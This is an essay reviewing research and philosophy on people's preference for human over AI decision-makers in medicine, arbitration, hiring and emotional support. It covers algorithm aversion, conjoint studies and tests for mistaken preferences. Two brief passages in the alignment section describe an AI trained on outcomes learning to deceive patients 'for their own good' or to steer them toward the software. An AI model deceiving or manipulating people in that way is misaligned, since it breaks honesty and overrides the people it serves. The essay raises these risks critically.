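# How much weight AI deployment decisions should give people's preference for human processes

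## What it means to prefer a human process

Hospitals, courts, employers and support services now use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that only people used to do. Some patients, claimants and job applicants would rather deal with a person, and some of them would prefer this even when the AI makes fewer mistakes. How much weight this preference deserves depends on what they want from a human process, which varies from case to case.

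A patient has a shadow on her lung scan. Her clinic offers to have an AI system read the scan and give her a result the same afternoon, but she says she would rather wait for a doctor.

A builder and a customer agree to settle their dispute over an unpaid bill through private arbitration instead of in court. The builder learns that an AI system will weigh the evidence and write the decision, and he objects. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that, in a related dispute in Canada, a decision set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI. A defendant facing prison could make the builder's objection with far more at stake.

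A man whose wife has died writes to a chatbot. The reply is kind and apt, but he wishes a person had written it. Around 25% of people report using AI for emotional support, according to a figure cited in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026).

### Process and outcome

The patient, the builder and the widower each have a process preference, which is a preference about who or what carries out a task rather than about its result. The patient and the builder also have outcome preferences, since she wants a correct diagnosis and he wants his money. A process preference may rest entirely on an outcome preference. If the patient wants a doctor only because she thinks doctors miss fewer tumours, she should drop that preference on learning that they miss more. But she might still want a doctor after learning this, in which case her preference doesn't rest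 only on accuracy.

In *Introducing Procedural Utility*, the economists Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003) use "procedural utility" for the well-being that people draw from how things happen, apart from the outcome. One of their examples is a faculty member who resents a decision she fully agrees with because nobody consulted her. Their stronger example is a 1993 study of litigants in court-ordered arbitration, who could accept the award or reject it and go to trial. The size of the award relative to the claim affected whether they accepted, but whether they thought the procedure was fair mattered much more. That study concerned ordinary arbitration, so it supports the claim that people care about process but leaves open whether they care about having a *human* process. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, comes closer to the second claim, since he lists "the identity of the chooser"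 among the things to which a person's preferences may be sensitive.

Process could be counted as one more outcome, which would make the distinction a matter of wording. If the patient enjoys seeing a doctor, then seeing a doctor is part of what she gets. Frey and colleagues concede that anyone may define "outcome" to include everything people value. They answer that economists in practice use the word for instrumental results, often measured in money, and that treating process separately helps explain behaviour that the usual models don't. A clinic that compares its doctors and its AI software on error rates alone will overlook the patient's reason for preferring a doctor, whether that reason is called a process or an outcome.

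Two more terms need fixing. A decision subject is the person whom a decision is about, such as a patient, a defendant or a job applicant. Decision subjects may see things differently from the designers of a system: Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, point out that a process can be fair by some objective standard and still not seem fair to them. They may also differ from onlookers, and a good deal of the evidence comes from onlookers. When Bansak and Paulson, in *Public Opinion on Fairness and Efficiency for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, had 9,030 respondents choose between humans and algorithms for pre-trial release and bank loans, the respondents were choosing for other people. (The widower fits the term badly, because nobody is deciding anything about him.)

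Human involvement means any arrangement in which a person makes the decision or can change it. It ranges from a person making the whole decision to a person quickly reviewing an AI's suggestion, so "a human is involved" can describe very different services.

### A value or a bias

One view is that the patient, the builder and the widower are entitled to what they want. People care how others treat them, and they learn something about where they stand from the procedure used. Frey and colleagues trace procedural utility to needs for autonomy, connection with others and a sense of competence, which error rates don't measure. On this view, a clinic that replies to the patient with accuracy figures may not be addressing her concern. Even commentators who like algorithms partly agree. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* warns against rejecting algorithms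 by reflex, but also says that human decisions in criminal trials and sentencing serve fairness and due process.

The opposite answer is that the preference is a bias that leads to worse results. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. People became especially averse to the algorithm after watching it work, even when they saw it beat the human, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. That aversion is hard to defend as a value, because people choosing a forecaster want good forecasts and it gave them worse ones.

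Preferring human judgment can do more harm in medicine and criminal justice. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) cite research on bail in which algorithms outperformed 90% of human judges. They also adopt the phrase "tragedy of algorithm aversion" to describe how people may resist algorithms most when decisions are most serious, and worse decisions do the most harm. They have in mind more crime, more imprisonment and more deaths from heart disease, and some of this harm falls on people who never expressed a preference.

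Sunstein and Gaffe themselves limit the claim that preferring a human is a bias. Writers use "algorithm aversion" whether the algorithm performs better, the human performs better, or nobody knows which does. Preferring the human looks like a serious mistake only when the algorithm performs better, and even then Sunstein and Gaffe write "appears to be", since someone might have a good reason to favour a human judge in a particular case. It is best to keep the term for cases where the algorithm performs better, and even there it does not settle whether the person is wrong.

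### Four concerns behind one sentence

Neither answer can be right in every case, because people who say "I want a person" can mean at least four different things.

The patient may mean that a doctor is more likely to be right, or to notice what is unusual about her. This is a concern about accuracy, and it rests on a belief that can be false. Studies of diagnostic performance provide direct evidence about that belief.

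The builder may mean that he wants to put his side to somebody who will take it in. Researchers on procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is made, use the word "voice" for the chance to put one's case to the decision-maker. Or he may want someone he can ask for reasons and hold responsible if he loses. This is answerability, and a process can provide voice without it, as when a judge listens patiently but gives no reasons for the decision.

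The widower wants whoever answers him to care about his loss. A more accurate chatbot would not give him that, and neither would a complaints office.

One person can hold several of these concerns at once. The patient with the shadow on her lung may want her scan read by whoever reads scans best, and also want a person in the room when she hears the result. A hospital that treats her request as a single wish will either give her a worse reading than she could have had or send her the news by app. Each concern therefore has to be tested separately, in a way that suits it, to tell whether it reflects a value or a mistake.

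Survey evidence fits the view that people's preference for human processes is partly, but not wholly, about performance. In a study by Simon Friis and James Riley, summarised in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 US adults rated samples from a list of 940 occupations. They rated each occupation twice, once for AI as it was at the time and once for an imagined AI that outperformed humans at lower cost. The public supported automating 30% of occupations in the first case and 58% in the second, so much of the resistance was about performance. Resistance did not change for clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Studies of simpler choices point the same way. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that cost, speed and accuracy strongly determine consumers' inclinations towards algorithms. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split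 about equally between a human and an algorithm, and that after learning something about the algorithm, a significant number moved towards it and a significant number did not move.

People can also prefer a machine process to a human one. Shi and colleagues analysed the beliefs of 1,894 participants and found that, overall, they expected a human listener to give more emotional support than an AI chatbot. They also expected the human to be more judgmental, by a wider margin, and the chatbot to be more confidential. A widower who is ashamed of something he said to his wife might choose the chatbot for those reasons.

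### How researchers measure the preference

A stated preference is what people say they would choose, while a revealed preference is what they choose when the choice has consequences. *Should I State or Should I Show?*, a 2026 experiment, compares the two. Its 296 subjects chose between lotteries presented in pairs. The researchers built two AI agents to predict each subject's choices in new pairs, one from instructions the subject had written and the other from the subject's past choices.

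Economists have leaned towards evidence from behaviour since the 1930s, when, as Frey and colleagues recount, they gave up on observing utility directly and began inferring it from what people do. Anyone can ask for a human doctor in a questionnaire without having to wait for one. But behaviour also misleads when people have few options. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers about employers that use AI in hiring. On five-point scales, intention to apply averaged 3.24 and belief that the practice is legitimate averaged 2.85. Some 7.8% doubted its legitimacy but meant to apply anyway, and an employer who counted applications would wrongly conclude that they were satisfied with the practice.

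Most of the evidence on process preferences concerns stated preferences, and it comes largely from two designs. One is the vignette experiment, in which participants read a short story about a decision and rate it. Researchers write several versions that differ in one respect, assign participants to versions at random, and compare the average ratings. Because assignment is random, any difference beyond sampling error must come from the detail that changed. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) used stories about predictive policing, school admissions and the matching of refugees to places, with four degrees of human involvement ranging from full human discretion to a decision by the machine alone. The method's weakness is that readers may fill in details the story leaves out. A reader told only that "an algorithm decided" may assume that it decided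 badly, so her low fairness rating reflects a guess about accuracy as well as a view about process.

The conjoint experiment deals with that by asking participants to choose between options described by several features. The features all vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each one affects the choice. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) describes the method's use in marketing, to estimate what customers will pay for product features, and in political science, to study attitudes to immigrants and candidates.

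The job-seeker study shows how this works. Each participant made eight choices between two hiring systems. In one of them, System A let the AI decide alone, wrongly rejected about 10% of qualified applicants and gave no explanation. In System B the AI made a suggestion and a human decided, the system wrongly rejected about 30%, and applicants got a meaningful explanation. Both systems let applicants ask for a human from the start or after a rejection, and neither had an independent bias audit. Someone who picks B might be after the human or the explanation, and one choice cannot tell us which. Over some 15,000 choices, however, systems with a human had on average the same mix of error rates, explanations and audits as systems without one. The researchers can then estimate, for human involvement,

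pull = Pr(chosen, given a human is involved) − Pr(chosen, given the AI decides alone),

averaged over all the other features. The technical name is the average marginal component effect.

These applicants gave human involvement about as much weight as a large gain in accuracy. The effect of human involvement was 0.272, or about 27 percentage points, and the effect of cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% was 0.285. Wang and colleagues could not distinguish the difference between these two effects from zero. The right to a human review after rejection had an effect of 0.156, and a bias audit had an effect of 0.068.

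That result is striking but easy to over-read. The estimate is an average, so a minority who always pick the human can outweigh a majority who lean slightly the other way. It is not an exchange rate and cannot be used to judge a cut from 3% to 1%. Participants had to choose one of the two systems, and the safeguards took no time or effort from them, whereas a real appeal takes both. "Human involvement" also included an arrangement in which the AI screened applicants first and a human chose among those who passed, so no human saw the applicants the AI screened out. Participants liked this only slightly less (by 0.030) than having the AI suggest and a human decide.

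### How the preference varies across life and work

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that looked beyond hiring, at 45 tasks in nine domains that an AI agent might do for people. Between April and July 2026, 289 US adults who had all used AI before each judged one task from each domain, which gave 2,601 judgments. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents trusted a human worker (mean 3.41) and a team of a human and an AI (3.43) about equally, and trusted an AI agent alone noticeably less (3.02).

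The domains differed a good deal. When asked how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, respondents gave these average answers:

| Domain | Desired automation (0 = none, 4 = the entire task) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
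| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Emotional support was an outlier. Respondents wanted the AI to do nothing at all in 31.8% of judgments about it, compared with 10.4% for travel, and trust in an AI agent fell to 2.49. Medicine was near the middle, close to ordinary office work, which may surprise readers who expect people to be most protective of their health.

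Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of wanting automation. Each extra point of trust was associated with about half a point more desired automation, other things equal. This is consistent with accuracy driving much of the preference, though a correlation cannot prove it. People who worried that life would become less fulfilling tended to want less automation. That worry concerns tasks people would otherwise do themselves, such as writing a journal or planning a trip, and differs from wanting a doctor instead of a machine. Only the trust questions compared a human worker with an AI.

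The sample also leans towards AI. About 62% of respondents had a positive or very positive attitude to it, so the general public may well want more human involvement than these figures suggest. The survey has no domain for courts or tribunals, and its one hiring task puts respondents in the employer's position. Respondents who wanted little or no automation could choose among reasons such as the seriousness of a mistake, the need for human judgment or oversight, and the need for empathy, but the list didn't include the builder's wish to put his case to someone.

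In their own words, respondents mostly described a mix of human and AI work. Among the 2,156 usable answers from people open to some AI help, 66% described the AI as assisting or working alongside them, 48% described it as acting on its own, and about a quarter described both. One respondent, asked about adjusting daily routines based on health information, wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes".

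## How to tell a value from a mistake

A survey can show how many people want a human doctor, but some of them may want one only because they have the facts wrong. Philosophers and economists have devised several tests for mistaken preferences, and four of them suit preferences about process. These tests detect different faults, so a preference can pass one and fail another.

### Informed preference

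The simplest check is whether people would still prefer a human process if they knew the relevant facts. The economist John Harsanyi, whose essay on morality and rational behaviour appears in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), held that morality should aim to satisfy people's preferences, but did not think their choices always reveal their true interests. He therefore distinguished the preferences people show from their informed preferences, the ones they would have with all the relevant information.

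Suppose the patient believes that doctors miss fewer tumours than software, but at her clinic the doctors miss 10 in every 100 and the software misses 6 (the figures are invented). The clinic can tell her this and ask again. If she now chooses the software, her first request rested on a false belief, and granting it would have given her less of what she wanted. Where nobody has measured the error rates, the clinic can still ask what she would prefer if her belief were false. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, regard such questions as a real improvement on taking people's reactions at face value, though they warn that existing beliefs can influence the answers.

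Richard Brandt and Peter Railton made the idea more demanding. Brandt called a desire rational only if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want her to want in her actual situation. In the case of the scan, this means asking what a fully informed patient would want for the patient who doesn't know what the shadow is. Her wishes for herself are no guide, because she would already know and would need nobody to read the scan.

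It is hard to say which facts to include when testing whether a preference survives information. A film of a tired radiologist at the end of a night shift and a film of someone reading a cancer diagnosis alone on a phone are both relevant and vivid, so a clinic could sway a patient either way by choosing which one to show. Survival is also an imperfect sign that a preference reflects a value, because a prejudice can survive any amount of information and repetition can wear away a harmless wish.

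Idealising can also replace the person's values with someone else's. A patient who knew all of radiology might think as radiologists do and find error rates reassuring, but it doesn't follow that the actual patient should. Nebel (2015) raises a similar worry in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*. He would need very different ambitions to live as a great basketball player instead of a decent philosopher, and he asks why a judgement about what is better for him should leave out the ambitions he has. The test is safest when the clinic corrects only the particular beliefs the patient relies on and then accepts her answer.

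### Equal accuracy

The equal-accuracy test asks whether someone still prefers a human when the human and the machine perform equally well. The builder can imagine a human arbitrator and an AI system that each reach the right award in 90 disputes out of 100. If he would then toss a coin, accuracy was all he cared about. If he still wants the human, he has some other reason, such as voice or answerability. (Some surveys go further and stipulate that the AI is better.)

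A preference that decides ties may still be very weak. To learn its strength, one has to improve the machine by degrees until the person wavers:

accuracy given up = human error rate − AI error rate at which the person is torn.

Suppose the patient would choose doctors who miss 10% of tumours over software that misses 8%, but hesitates once the software misses only 7%. She would accept a miss rate about three percentage points higher to have a doctor. If 5% of shadows like hers are tumours, her extra chance of a missed tumour is 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, or 15 in 10,000. She might reasonably accept that to have a person read the scan and be accountable for the reading. Across a million such patients, the same choice would mean 1,500 more missed tumours, so a preference that is sensible for one person can be alarming as a policy.

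Some people have no exact figure for how much accuracy they would give up to have a doctor instead of software. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people readily trade their values off against each other when they buy groceries or plan a trip. In harder choices, they may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. A patient might be torn between a doctor and software that misses 7% of cases, and just as torn if the software misses 5%. If she had found the two equally good at 7%, the improvement should make her prefer the software. Asking her how much accuracy a doctor is worth will produce a number that doesn't mean much.

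Two readers with the same error rate can also make different errors, so a patient with an unusual chest has good reason to ask which reader does badly on unusual chests. The test barely makes sense for the widower, because condolences have no error rate.

### The reversal test

People may want a human simply because a human has always done the job. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define "status quo bias" as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite, for example, a survey in which California electricity customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers had. Among those with the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

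Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies when someone objects to changing a quantity in one direction. If she also objects to changing it in the opposite direction, she owes an explanation of why the present amount is best, because a quantity that can take many values is rarely at its best one by chance. Without an explanation, it is fair to suspect status quo bias. Their main example is human intelligence, since most people who oppose raising it would also oppose lowering it.

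Suppose software already sorts the documents in the builder's arbitration, and he objects to letting it write the award as well. If he wouldn't want people to go back to sorting the documents by hand, he has to explain why automation should stop exactly where it is now. He can do so by saying that somebody has to consider his argument to decide the case, but not to sort the documents.

One variant is to imagine that AI judges were the custom and ask whether we would want to switch to humans. This is closer to a sign of status quo bias that Nebel gives than to Bostrom and Ord's test, which they limit to quantities that vary continuously. Nebel's sign is that a person probably has the bias if she would lose her preference on learning that the option was not the status quo. Suppose software has settled building disputes for a century, and someone proposes handing them to retired lawyers, who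 take months longer and disagree with one another about similar cases. If a builder who now prefers human judges would welcome the lawyers because he could argue his case to them, he is not just attached to custom. He probably is if he would find the proposal absurd. This variant is hard to apply because few of us know what we would think if we had grown up in such a world.

Even a preference for the status quo can have good grounds. Bostrom and Ord accept that the United States may be right to keep its customary units, although metric units are better, because switching would be so disruptive. A court that adopted AI judges would have to rewrite its rules and retrain its staff. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to remove this kind of disruption by moving British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without accidents, confusion or new signs. Many people would then see no reason to stay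 on the left. If a similar genie offered to convert the courts and the builder still preferred a human judge, his reason could not be the disruption of switching.

Bostrom and Ord's stronger version, the double reversal test, is meant to account for such drawbacks. Suppose a poison in the water lowers everyone's intelligence and a permanent therapy makes up the loss. When the poison clears, intelligence will rise above its old level. Nobody would add more poison to prevent that, so, they argue, raising intelligence would have been good from the start. The argument doesn't apply well to arbitration. If AI arbitrators filled in during a shortage of human ones and the humans then came back, the system would be faster than before, and few people would slow it down to its old speed. That would show that faster decisions are good, but not who should make them.

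Attachment is another possible reason to keep things as they are. In an experiment Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers randomly gave students a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered a swap, and about 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which need not be irrational. They add that someone judging what is best overall must consider other people's feelings and not simply follow her own. The clinic should therefore count the patient's attachment to a doctor she has known for twenty years. A hospital director's fondness for hospitals as they used to be is a much weaker reason to keep software out of them.

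The philosopher G. A. Cohen went further and argued that we have reason to preserve valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. Nebel illustrates this with the biblical Job, whose ten new children do not make up for the ones he lost. According to a review of Cohen's book *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his grounds include the value a thing has through people's relationships with it and the value it has as the particular thing it is. A long-standing practice in which citizens judge one another might have both kinds of value. But Nebel works out what follows from Cohen's principle without defending it, and he grants that stronger reasons can outweigh it. The principle also gives no support to an unjust practice, however old.

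Other critics question how widely the reversal test applies. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that it is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord suppose, and that they overlook a way defenders of the status quo can answer it. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that our inherited inclinations probably carry some adaptive value whether or not we can explain them. That is a weak reason to distrust software in particular, because our ancestors never encountered AI arbitrators and inclinations that helped them can harm us now. Bostrom and Ord give the example of a sweet tooth, which helped our ancestors but harms people surrounded by sugar.

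Much of the preference for human processes can still be defended without appealing to habit. In *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, Hirmiz (2024) classes the status quo and unfamiliarity arguments against medical AI as "weak dismissible arguments". She still opposes replacing clinicians, partly because she thinks AI has a limited capacity for compassion and partly because there may be nobody to hold responsible when it does harm.

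### Preferences that express contempt

Some preferences involve no false belief or attachment to custom but still deserve little weight because of what the person wants. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, starts from the problem that a morality that counts only how far people get what they want cannot distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging his sadism, if both satisfy him equally. The usual remedy is to give other people rights that protect them from such wishes. Goodin thinks that before resorting to this, we should look at what lies beneath a preference and see whether we can "launder" it, keeping the part that deserves respect.

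The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a related distinction between personal preferences, which are about what a person gets himself, and external preferences, which are about what other people get. If a government counts external preferences, a person's share comes to depend on how much others like or despise him. The two kinds can also mix. A student may want classmates of his own race, which sounds like a wish about his own education but rests on contempt for other people. Chang (2000) discusses these mixed cases in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, under the heading of objectionable preferences.

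The builder's preference could rest on bias. Suppose his customer is an immigrant, and he wants a human arbitrator because he expects a local man to take his side. One can ask whether he would still want a human who was just as likely to sympathise with the customer. If he would, he still wishes to be heard by a person, even without the bias. If he wouldn't, he was asking for bias, and nobody owes him that. Patients who ask for or against particular clinicians raise the same difficulty.

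But excluding every external preference would go too far. Someone who expects never to stand trial may believe that defendants are entitled to a human judge. Her preference is external, like those of Bansak and Paulson's respondents, but it involves no contempt. It is better to treat it as an opinion about what courts owe people, and ask whether it is right, than to add it to a count of what people want or throw it out. The test also depends on knowing people's motives, which they hide and sometimes don't know themselves.

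### Preferences without a good explanation

The widower may be unable to say why he would rather a person had written to him. Nebel argues that a preference is not irrational merely because it lacks a motive or an explanation. He discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who would choose several hours of agony next Tuesday over five minutes of slight pain on any other day. The problem is what this man prefers, because agony hurts as much on a Tuesday, and explaining how he came to feel this way would not fix that. The widower ignores nothing comparable. He may be more like someone who enjoys the bitterness of beer and doesn't need a reason to.

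A bad origin also doesn't show that a preference is a mistake. Nebel imagines that people began driving on one side of the road because of superstition, and points out that this would not show whether they have reason to keep driving there today. The widower's wish for a person to have thought about his wife may have come from films about cold, scheming machines. If the films also convinced him that the chatbot means him harm, he should doubt that belief, since films are poor evidence about chatbots. But his wish doesn't depend on that belief being true.

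The origin of a preference looks more troubling when people have learned to want only what they can get. A benefits claimant who has never had a hearing may stop wanting one and say she is happy with the automated decision. According to Nebel, her preference is discredited if what she prefers is bad for her, but not merely because she adapted to her circumstances. Anyone who criticises her contentment therefore has to argue that a hearing is worth having. That argument assumes some things are worth wanting regardless of what a person actually wants, and philosophers who think all reasons come from a person's own preferences deny this.

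### The case against paternalism

Finding a mistake in someone's preference doesn't entitle others to overrule it. In 1859, John Stuart Mill argued against paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice for her own good. He said that people usually know their own circumstances better than those who would decide for them, and that a person's life is hers to run even when she runs it badly. A patient, for example, knows how she will feel during a week of waiting for a result, and a clinic that saves money by using software is a poor judge of what is good for her.

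Mill thought a passer-by may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Correcting the patient's false belief about error rates interferes with her even less. The argument against paternalism also applies only to adults who are able to decide, and it doesn't cover choices that harm other people. It doesn't oblige the clinic to supply a doctor either. If the clinic refuses because its doctors are busy with sicker patients, it isn't claiming to know her interests better than she does, so she needs a different argument against the refusal.

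Deception is a less visible form of paternalism. Kazeev and Phan describe a "paternalism loophole" in systems that developers train to produce good outcomes. Patients who are overconfident in a treatment are more likely to stick to it, so such a system could learn to mislead them for their own good. Kazeev and Phan would require the system to be honest, whatever the benefit of a lie. The same rule would forbid a clinic to let a patient wrongly believe that a doctor had read her scan, even if the belief helped her sleep. The clinic could still choose how and when to tell her, as an honest clinician does.

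### Which preferences an AI system should follow

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in line with human values, face more general versions of the same questions. Suppose an AI assistant is booking the patient's appointment. It could follow her stated preference and book the doctor. It could follow her informed preference, either by telling her the error rates or by predicting what she would say if she knew them. Or it could follow an idealised preference, the one she would have after unlimited reflection.

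Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any of these can be the final standard, because preferences derive from a person's values and reasons. They think informed preferences work well when people change their minds because they have learned something. But if the widower gets used to the chatbot and stops minding, he is no better informed than before, and the idea of informed preference doesn't determine whether to follow his old wish or his new one. The chatbot may even have caused the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects more generally that if the whole aim is to satisfy expressed preferences, a system that respects people looks the same as one that wins their compliance by shaping what they want.

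*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that a preference captures the result of someone's reasoning about values but omits the reasoning. A note that the patient asked for a doctor, for instance, doesn't show which of the four concerns lay behind her request. Preferences also change, but according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), common training methods fix a snapshot of them when developers collect the data. A system trained on the judgements of people who distrusted medical AI could keep acting on that distrust after they changed their minds.

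Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to align AI systems with norms suited to their roles instead. They argue that much training already works this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model on their judgments. These people mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they want it for themselves. A general assistant would be held to the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know a person's values, helps her make an informed choice when the choice is hard, and respects other people's interests. Such an assistant would tell the patient the error rates and the waiting time, then book whichever option she chose.

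Under this proposal, preferences are still evidence, but they no longer settle everything. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of an AI mediator, which should meet standards of procedural fairness and impartiality. By the same reasoning, an AI arbitrator would have to hear the builder's side even if he hadn't thought to ask. But norms for AI arbitrators don't determine whether AI should arbitrate at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the norms, which would at least give the builder a say. Existing norms can't simply replace that negotiation because, as *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns, they may encode exclusion or domination.

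Kazeev and Phan agree that preferences are the wrong target but distrust the negotiation, because people with bad values could use it to legitimise them. They propose a fixed minimum standard, which is that AI systems should be competent within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond that, systems should adapt to people's differing values wherever no external benchmark shows that one side is right. By this criterion, an AI system shouldn't humour the patient if she is wrong that doctors miss fewer tumours, because clinics can check that against results. But it should adapt to her wish for a person to answer for the reading, since no benchmark shows that she is wrong to want that.

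Kazeev and Phan's advice to train systems for outcomes rather than approval is harder to reconcile with process preferences. If developers score a booking assistant only on tumours found, training will reward it for steering the patient towards the software. Kazeev and Phan do let the user's own goal determine what counts as success, but this protects the patient's wish only if the developers treat "a doctor reads my scan" as part of her goal.

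## Being diagnosed: beliefs about accuracy

The patient with the shadow on her lung may want a doctor only because she expects a doctor to be right more often. This reason for wanting a person is the easiest to check, since a clinic can count missed tumours. Many patients share her doubts about AI. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 43.6% of some 13,500 patients trusted AI to give them accurate information about their diagnosis. Among patients who called themselves experts on AI, 77.3% were confident that it would improve health care, compared with 48.5% of all patients. But there were only 211 of these experts, and they may have learned about AI because they already liked it.

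### Why people expect a person to do better

One explanation is that seeing a machine make a mistake puts people off it, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015. Their participants used details from business students' applications, for example, to predict how well the students had done, and a statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants saw how the model performed, some saw how a human performed, some saw both and some neither. All of them then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next predictions or a human's.

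A participant who sees the model make a badly wrong prediction about a student might conclude that it will keep making the same mistake, whereas she would expect a person to learn from it. Participants did rate people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. But anyone who watches even a good model will usually soon see it make a mistake. If the model is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and the human in 30, someone who watches ten of the model's predictions has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing at least one error. If one error is enough to make her reject the model, she will usually end up relying on the human, who is less accurate.

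Her belief about learning can be true, since a fixed formula doesn't improve, but developers update many AI systems. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 905 participants on tasks including tattoo design. The preference for humans fell significantly when both the humans and the AI showed improvement over time. A clinic could therefore show the patient its software's current error rate and how that rate has changed.

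Another explanation is that people think a machine will overlook what is unusual about them. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, called this worry "uniqueness neglect". In one experiment they offered students a free stress assessment and said that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of past cases. 40% signed up when the provider was a doctor, compared with 26% when it was a computer with the same record. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers presented the AI's care as personalised, and when participants were choosing for somebody else.

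Patients can have the same worry about doctors. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues' *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research in which patients were more likely to prefer an AI diagnosis if they believed that clinicians would not consider their unique characteristics. A woman whose doctors have blamed every symptom on her weight might expect software to assess her symptoms more closely.

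Uniqueness neglect isn't always a mistake. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema, which anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule. But being unusual gives the patient a reason to prefer a doctor only under fairly narrow conditions. The unusual fact has to bear on the diagnosis, and the software has to lack it or mishandle it, while the doctor notices it and gives it the right weight. A scar from childhood tuberculosis might qualify, if the software sees only the scan and the doctor has read her history. A strong sense of being one of a kind does not. (People may have similar doubts about an AI judge faced with an unusual set of facts.)

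Other experiments from the same period found the opposite of algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked people to estimate something, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise. Everyone got the same advice, but some people thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved:

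weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight people give to advice is how far they move towards it from their own estimate, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who guesses 70 kilos, hears 80 and settles on 76 has given the advice a weight of 0.6. Participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, discounted the algorithm's advice and were less accurate as a result.

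These results can be reconciled because Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm fail, whereas the aversion in the 2015 experiments appeared among people who had.

### When people prefer the AI

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Lu and seven colleagues, combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Lu, of the MIT Sloan School of Management, wanted to reconcile the 2015 and 2019 findings, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. Lu and colleagues propose that people consider whether the AI is more capable than a human at the task and whether the task calls for treating each person individually. People preferred the AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable and saw no need for individual treatment, and preferred humans by 0.50 in all other cases.

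Those are moderate differences. If ratings of humans and of AI both follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.50 in the human's favour means that a random rating of the human will be higher than a random rating of the AI about 64% of the time. With a gap of 0.27 in the AI's favour, the AI's rating will be higher about 58% of the time. Many people will differ from the average in both cases.

Proof of accuracy may therefore not be enough to overcome patients' aversion. Lu and colleagues would still expect aversion from a patient who accepts that the software is better at reading scans in general but thinks her own scan needs individual attention. However, they compared different studies, so their results don't establish that changing a patient's belief would change her choice. They also found stronger aversion in countries with high education and internet use, which doesn't fit the idea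 that people avoid AI mainly because they know little about it.

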